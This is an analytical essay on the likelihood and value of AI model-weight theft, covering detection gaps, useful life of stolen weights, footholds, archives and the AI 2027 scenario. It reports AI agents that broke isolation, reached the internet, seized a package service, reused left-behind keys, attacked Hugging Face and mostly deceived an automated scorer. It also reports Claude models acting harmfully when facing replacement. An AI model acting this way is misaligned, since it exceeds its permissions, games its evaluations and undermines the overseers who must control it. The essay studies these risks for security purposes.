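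In September 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a confirmed theft of model weights before 2027 at 7%. As of early December, no confirmed theft is widely known. If confirmation was equally likely on every day after the forecast, the chance of it coming in the four weeks left before 2027 is below 2%.

The chance that the agents took weights falls more slowly. Suppose the forecasters thought a theft was 14% likely and that, if one had happened, there was a 50% chance somebody would confirm it by the deadline. If the deadline passes without a confirmation, the chance that the agents took weights will still be about 7.5%.

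### Noticing an intrusion and understanding it

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

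Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists this delay of about a week among the main findings. Even on 19 July, the agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert that started the investigation.

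These agents made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI found that they mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer. A foreign intelligence agency would try much harder to stay unnoticed. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring should help detect agents, but not human intruders, whose reasoning the company can't read.

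The agents' successive attempts were also far from independent. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. The package service was another common cause, since agents used it to communicate, reach the internet and get into OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI concluded that its security controls need to be independent of one another.

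The four breaches without a known loss of weights are weak evidence that weights are safe. Even if no weights were taken in any of them, that record is compatible with any chance of loss up to 53% per breach. Also, none of the intruders is known to have been looking for weights.

### What years without a known theft show

A longer record without thefts should lower the estimated risk. In the earlier example, a company's yearly chance of theft is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, so the expected risk for the first year is 15.5%.

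Suppose that three years pass without a theft, and that the company would have noticed any. The chance of three such years is 0.99³, or 97%, at the low rate and 0.7³, or 34%, at the high rate. Since the odds were equal at the start, the chance that the high rate is correct is now

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.970) = 26%.

The expected risk for the fourth year is therefore 0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 1%, or about 8.6%.

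If only half of all thefts become known, the yearly chance of a known theft is 0.5% at the low rate and 15% at the high rate. The chance of three years without a known theft then rises to 61% at the high rate. After three such years, the high rate still has a 38% chance of being correct, and the expected risk falls only to 12.1%. It would fall to 8.6% after about six and a half years without a known theft.

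The table repeats the calculation for other shares, always after three years without a known theft.

| Share of thefts that become known | Chance that the high rate is correct | Expected risk next year | Chance that a hidden theft has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Half | 38% | 12.1% | 18% |
| A quarter | 44% | 13.9% | 26% |
| A tenth | 48% | 14.9% | 31% |
| None | 50% | 15.5% | 34% |

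The share of thefts that become public probably depends on the thief. Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan wanted people to have it, but a state has good reasons to keep a theft secret. It may want to use the same route to steal the next model, and exposure can bring sanctions or retaliation. It can also run a stolen model on its own computers, where the company cannot see it.

Openly using a stolen model would not necessarily expose the theft. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models the companies allegedly copied. If a Chinese model behaves much like Claude, distillation could therefore explain the resemblance without any theft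 of weights. Distillation may also be one reason for the lack of known thefts, since a company that can copy many of a model's abilities this way has less need to steal its weights.

Skilled intruders can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2020 Russian intelligence spent months inside US government networks before the operation was discovered in December. It had entered through a tampered update to SolarWinds software. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads more than a year and a half after he made them. Such delays make years without a known theft weaker evidence of low risk, even if every theft eventually becomes known. If thefts take two years to surface, three years without a known theft are evidence only about the first year, and the expected risk falls from 15.5% to only 13.0%.

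The public learns of a theft only if someone notices and discloses it. If the US government learned of about half of all thefts, roughly as Dean's respondents expected, and announced half of those, the public would hear of about a quarter.

### Several companies and one blind spot

The public record should be stronger evidence because it covers several companies. Suppose five companies have the same yearly risk, again either 1% or 30%, and thefts at different companies are independent. Three years with no publicly known theft at any of them give 15 company-years of evidence. The expected risk for each company next year is then 1.2% if every theft becomes known, and 3.5% if half do.

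These figures are much lower than 8.6% and 12.1%, but they depend on knowing what share of thefts become known. The companies face the same foreign agencies and probably use similar monitoring tools, so if one can't detect a certain kind of theft, the others may not be able to either. If there is a 50% chance that half of thefts become known at all five companies and a 50% chance that none do, the expected risk is 11.5%, and most of the benefit of pooling the companies is lost.

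In that example, 15 company-years without a known theft also raise the probability that thefts never become known from 50% to 66%. The lack of known thefts is evidence of poor detection as well as of a low theft rate. Someone who finds the record reassuring needs a separate reason to think that a company would notice a theft, such as regular tests in which a hired team tries to copy decoy weights without setting off an alarm.

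Quiet years from 2023 to 2025 also say less about 2027 if the yearly theft rate has risen since.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents at a lab can have authorised access to sensitive systems, as employees do. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They want the US government to test and monitor the models it uses much as it vets and monitors its staff.

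That is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but adding 10,000 agents to the formula as 10,000 independent insiders would be a mistake. The agents may all be copies of one model, and in that case training has given either all of them a tendency to steal or none of them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has such a tendency, and that if it does, each of its 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of trying to take the weights. The average chance per agent is then 0.005%, and treating the agents as independent gives a 39% chance of at least one attempt. The correct figure is 5%, because the tendency is a common cause shared by all the agents, like a foreign agency's decision to start a recruitment campaign. Doubling the number of agents would hardly change that figure.

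The July incident is the best available evidence of agents acting alike. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them joined the message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If there were 20,000 agents in total, those 700 were 3.5% of them, and at that rate only about 42 of the 1,200 would have joined the attack if the agents had acted independently.

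The agents joined the attack only partly because they were copies. They also read one another's messages, and many had the same kind of impossible task. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved. More than one model was involved, and at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Copies of a model can behave differently, especially when they have different instructions, so counting them all as a single insider slightly overcorrects for their similarity.

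Agents that act alike are less likely to include a lone thief, but more dangerous if they do steal, because hundreds may take part at once. They are also poor checks on one another. If a lab requires a second agent to approve each request to read the weights, and that agent is a copy of the first, whatever led the first to make a bad request may lead the second to approve it.

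## Fast model replacement and the useful life of stolen weights

A yearly theft rate counts every theft equally, whichever model the thief takes. But a stolen model loses much of its value once the thief can get something as good elsewhere, and AI companies now replace their best models every few months. A stolen model's useful life is how long it gives the thief something they can't get elsewhere. If that time is short, a theft within the next five years can be likely even though thieves rarely hold a current model.

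### How long a model leads and how long it stays in service

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model. On those scores, GPT-5 led when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and by 23 April 2026 six newer models had taken the lead in turn, the last of them a version of GPT-5.5. The average lead lasted 43 days, though GPT-5 led for 103 days and two of its successors for only two weeks each. Some of these changes may be noise, because the leaders' scores often differ by only a point or two, which is less than the margins of error.

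Each company also replaces its own models quickly. Anthropic released eight models in its Opus series between May 2025 and September 2026, one every ten weeks on average. Model retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's similar list, and Google's release notes. The dates for December 2026 come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

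| Model | Released | Days until the company's next flagship | End of service | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 154 | 1 December 2026 | 532 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 98 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 28 | 1 April 2027 | 504 |
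| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | 93 | 9 March 2026 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 | 22 January 2027 | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 28 | 15 December 2026 | 63 |

Most of these models stay in service for 12 to 18 months, long after their makers have something better. Google has started to move faster. From 15 December, only nine weeks after Gemini 4 Argon's release, it will send all requests for that model to a newer one, Gemini 4 Carbon.

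While a company serves a model, its weights sit on working computers where a thief might reach them. Companies serve models for much longer than those models lead, so some thefts would yield an outdated model.

Stolen weights are useful to most thieves until an open model matches them. Open models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A better model offered only through its maker's service doesn't replace stolen weights, because customers must use it under the maker's controls. Thieves can run stolen weights or an open model without those controls.

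### How soon open models catch up

The newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other general measures are close to the lower figure. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

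The gap is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry puts the best open model of October 2026 six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its general capabilities about eight months behind.

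The choice of tests explains part of the spread in estimates. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, but only four to six months behind on those with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

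An average gap can also understate how long a particular model stays useful. On Epoch AI's scores, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April 2026, 256 days after GPT-5 came out. Another open model, GLM-5.1, had come within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 two weeks earlier. The first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6's score, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out only five months before Kimi K2.6. The two gaps differ because the top closed score rises in jumps, and Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who stole GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had a better model than any open one for about eight months.

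All these estimates start from a model's public release, but companies use their models internally first. If a thief takes a model three months before its release and open models match it six months after its release, the thief has nine months of use. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks there is decent value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. He thinks stolen weights give a thief little extra value if open models are only a couple of months behind.

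Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the useful life of stolen weights, with a plausible range of about three to ten months. This estimate is too long for a thief with good models of its own, such as a Chinese company close behind the American ones, because that thief can catch up without an open model.

### Three questions with different answers

Suppose thieves steal model weights from one company an average of 0.3 times a year, the thefts are independent, and each yields the company's newest model, which stays useful for six months. The rate is invented, but it gives a 26% chance of at least one theft in a year, close to the 24% that the Metaculus forecast of October 2025 implies, though that forecast covered more than thefts from one company.

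Someone worried about theft could be asking any of three questions. Let r be the yearly theft rate, L the useful life of stolen weights in years, and T the number of years considered.

1. Does anyone steal a given model while it matters? The model is worth stealing for half a year, in which the expected number of thefts is rL = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rL) = 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14%.
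2. Does anyone steal any model within five years? The expected number of thefts is rT = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rT) = 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%.
3. For what share of the time does a thief hold a current model? At any given moment, a thief holds one if a theft took place in the previous six months. The chance of that is again 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14%, and in the long run the chance at a random moment equals the share of time.

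The first and third answers agree because both depend on the chance of a theft in half a year. The third assumes that the six months begin with the theft. If every model instead expires six months after its release, when the next one replaces it, a thief who steals one in the fourth month can use it for only two or three months. The share of time in which a thief holds usable weights is then 1 − (1 − exp(−rL)) / (rL), or about 7%.

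The first two answers are consistent. A company that releases a model every six months releases ten in five years. Each has an 86% chance of not being stolen during its useful life, so the chance that none is stolen is 0.86^10, or about 22%, and the chance that thieves steal at least one is about 78%.

Releasing models faster does not change this total. If the company releases a model every three months and each stays useful for three months, the chance of losing a given model falls to 7%. But the company releases twenty models in five years, and the chance of losing at least one of them is still 78%.

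The table applies the same formula to other rates and periods. For periods up to a year, each entry is the chance that thieves steal a given model during its useful life, and also the share of time they hold a current model. The last row is the chance of at least one theft in five years.

| Period | 0.1 thefts a year | 0.3 thefts a year | 1 theft a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 7% | 22% |
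| 6 months | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 8 months | 6% | 18% | 49% |
| 1 year | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5 years | 39% | 78% | 99% |

Which answer matters depends on the harm one fears. A state that wants to keep pace with the leading companies needs a current model most of the time, and at 0.3 thefts a year it would have one for about eight months out of sixty. For Aschenbrenner's worst case, the theft of a model that can do AI research, the first question is the right one to ask about that model, but the rate of theft may be well above the company's usual rate because more agencies will try to steal it. The 78% matters to someone who thinks a single stolen model could do lasting damage.

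People who argue from thousands of employees and many years usually arrive at a figure like the 78%, but that figure does not imply that a rival will have the best American model whenever it wants.

### Footholds

These answers assume that each theft requires a new break-in. A thief who keeps access to the network can take each new model as it appears, so replacing models quickly gives little protection.

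Suppose that a thief gains a foothold once every five years on average and keeps it for a year. During that year the thief always has the newest model, and when the company closes the foothold, the last stolen model stays useful for another six months. Each foothold therefore covers a year and a half. If f is the yearly rate of new footholds and D is how long each lasts, the share of time with a current model is

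1 − exp(−f(D + L)) = 1 − exp(−0.2 × 1.5) = 26%.

If the thief took one model and left at once, D would be zero and the share would be 1 − exp(−0.1), or 10%. Staying also raises the chance that any given model is stolen while it matters from 10% to 26%. But the chance of at least one theft in five years is 63% in both cases, because the number of break-ins is the same.

With a new model every six months, a foothold that lasts a year overlaps the lives of three models. At 0.2 footholds a year, the expected number of stolen models is therefore 0.6 a year. Treating those thefts as independent would give a 95% chance of at least one in five years instead of 63%. That would be a mistake, because the same foothold exposes all three models, which increases the number lost without making a first loss more likely.

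Faster replacement does little against a thief who keeps access. If the useful life falls from six months to three, the share of time falls from 10% to 5% for a thief who takes one model and leaves, but only from 26% to 22% for one who stays a year. Finding the intruder sooner would help more. With a useful life of six months, cutting the intruder's access from a year to three months lowers the share from 26% to 14%.

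Nobody has published how long intruders usually keep access to an AI company's systems. The Russian hackers who used SolarWinds software stayed in government networks for months, so a year is possible but probably longer than usual. An intruder can also leave a way back in, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Old weights stay in storage

Companies do not delete a model when they stop serving it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists.

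Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular old models, and researchers want to compare them with new ones. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also thought it possible, though speculative, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

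By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired 20 versions of Claude from its own service. If it has kept them all, a thief who reached the archive could take 20 models at once, but most would be worth little because open models are better.

Archived weights should be easier to guard than weights in use. A company can encrypt the files, disconnect the storage and give very few people access, because nobody needs the model every day. But Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, which would put their weights back in use.

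Retiring a model does not always remove it from every working computer either. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Claude service. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

The long period in storage can matter even if the yearly risk is small. If a model has a theft rate of 0.1 a year during 14 months of service and 0.005 a year during 25 years in an archive, each period contributes about 0.12 expected thefts. The chance of theft is 11% during service and 21% over both periods. The later risk therefore nearly doubles the total for a model that remains dangerous, but it is almost irrelevant for a model that open competitors overtake within a year.

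### Relative and lasting value

How long a stolen model stays useful depends on what the thief wants it for. A rival company gains only if the model is better than what it already has, so its gain shrinks with every new release. A group that wants help with a weapon needs a model that is good enough for that purpose, and the release of a better one does not make the stolen model less capable.

Replacing models quickly gives no protection if a stolen model remains dangerous after the company has replaced it. Suppose that from some date every model a company makes could help build a biological weapon. A single theft after that date would give the thief this help permanently. At 0.3 thefts a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is 78%.

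This applies only if the thief can't get the same help from an open model. If open models gain a dangerous skill six months after the closed ones, the theft brings the danger forward by up to six months, and after that it adds little to what anyone can download. Open models may already provide some levels of hacking skill, so a thief who wants only those wouldn't need to steal a model. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update (listed among the publications on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

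However, open models may not catch up on the most dangerous skills as quickly as they do overall. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that it saw in two closed models of April 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July, it performed significantly below the most recent closed models. Open developers may also remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, or governments may forbid them to release the most capable models. Either would lengthen the useful life of a stolen closed model, because thieves would have no open model to use instead.

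Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, expects governments to react this way. It argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that even a small AI-assisted attack would set off panic and bans. It notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. But it concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning. A ban would also do nothing about a copy that someone had already stolen.

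How long a stolen model stays dangerous depends on the type of danger. A model that finds software flaws loses some of its value as companies repair the flaws it can find, which they can do using newer models. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen probably keeps its value longer, because vaccines and other defences take more time to develop and distribute than a software update. A stolen model therefore has no single useful life, since the same file could be worthless to a rival company after six months and still useful to a terrorist group years later.

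### Slow operations and slow copying

A short useful life makes a model's weights less rewarding to steal if the theft takes a long time. A state agency that began a standard year-long operation (RAND's OC4) against GPT-5 on the day of its release would have finished in August 2026, more than three months after Kimi K2.6 overtook GPT-5.

But an agency rarely needs to choose one model at the start. If it spends a year getting into OpenAI's network, it can take whichever model is newest by then. The year is wasted only if the work was specific to one model, such as recruiting an engineer who then moves to another project.

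The time needed to copy the weights is harder to avoid, because copying begins only after the thief has found the file. Dean's thief of December 2026 moves 2.5 terabytes a month, so an 8-terabyte model takes a little over three months to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier that month. If the thief starts on the day of release and the gap between open and closed models stays the same, the copy will be complete at about the time an open model matches the stolen one.

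Copying time therefore shortens the period in which a theft can usefully start. If a model's weights are useful for six months after release and copying takes three months, the thief has to start within the first three months. Assuming an average of 0.3 attempts a year that would succeed given enough time, the chance of getting a useful copy of a given model falls from 14% to 7%. If copying takes six months, the chance falls to zero. Limiting outgoing data and replacing models quickly therefore reinforce each other, except for models that remain dangerous long after release.

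### Whether repeated theft pays

A thief who wants to keep a current model has to steal new weights repeatedly. If stolen weights stay useful for six months and the thief has no lasting access to the developer's systems, an average of two successful thefts a year would provide a current model only 63% of the time, because thefts that happen at random are sometimes more than six months apart.

If the company meets Dean's standard for SL4, each standard state operation has a 5% chance of success. Two successes a year would then require 40 operations, at up to $10 million each. A determined state could afford $400 million, but it would also need about 4,000 people working against one company, at RAND's scale of about 100 people per operation. If each operation had a 1% chance of success, the state would need 200 of them.

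For that cost, the thief gains a lead of a few months over models that anyone can download for free. Banerjee doubts that this is worth much money. He argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Other countries might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but he is unsure, partly because open models are so close behind.

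His argument is convincing for thieves who want money. It is weaker for a state that fears falling behind in a race to automate AI research, since a few months' lead could then be worth far more than the operation costs. Later thefts are also much cheaper than the first, because an agency that still has access doesn't have to pay for another break-in. The main added burden is the risk that copying each new model will expose the agency.

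### Why China steals only once in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario depends on the same considerations. In it, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in early 2027 but never steals its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. A reader in an online discussion called this naive, arguing that China already had spies inside the company, understood how it built its models, and could train its own models on the answers of OpenBrain's models.

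One of the scenario's writers replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice to leave it out had been a toss-up. The writer gave two reasons for that choice. OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so another stolen model would not have been worth the higher cost.

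How long stolen weights stay useful also depends on the thief's own progress, so measuring the gap against open models can be misleading. A country three months behind gets at most about three months' advantage from a stolen model, and loses part of that while it prepares the theft and copies the file.

A commenter who read the scenario before publication thought China would probably have stolen again. OpenBrain's defence relied on making a very large file slow to copy, but the commenter had come to expect smaller models that gain more of their ability in the later stages of training, and better ways to compress what those stages add. A thief who already had Agent-2 might then need to steal much less than a whole new model. In that case the first theft would make the second easier, whereas the formula for independent thefts assumes that one theft does not affect the chance of another.

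The same commenter pointed out that AI research in the story speeds up so much in 2027 that a theft that takes months can happen only a few times before AI becomes extremely powerful. OpenBrain also has only three main models before its security becomes strong in December, so one theft takes a third of the models that matter, and a second would make it two thirds.
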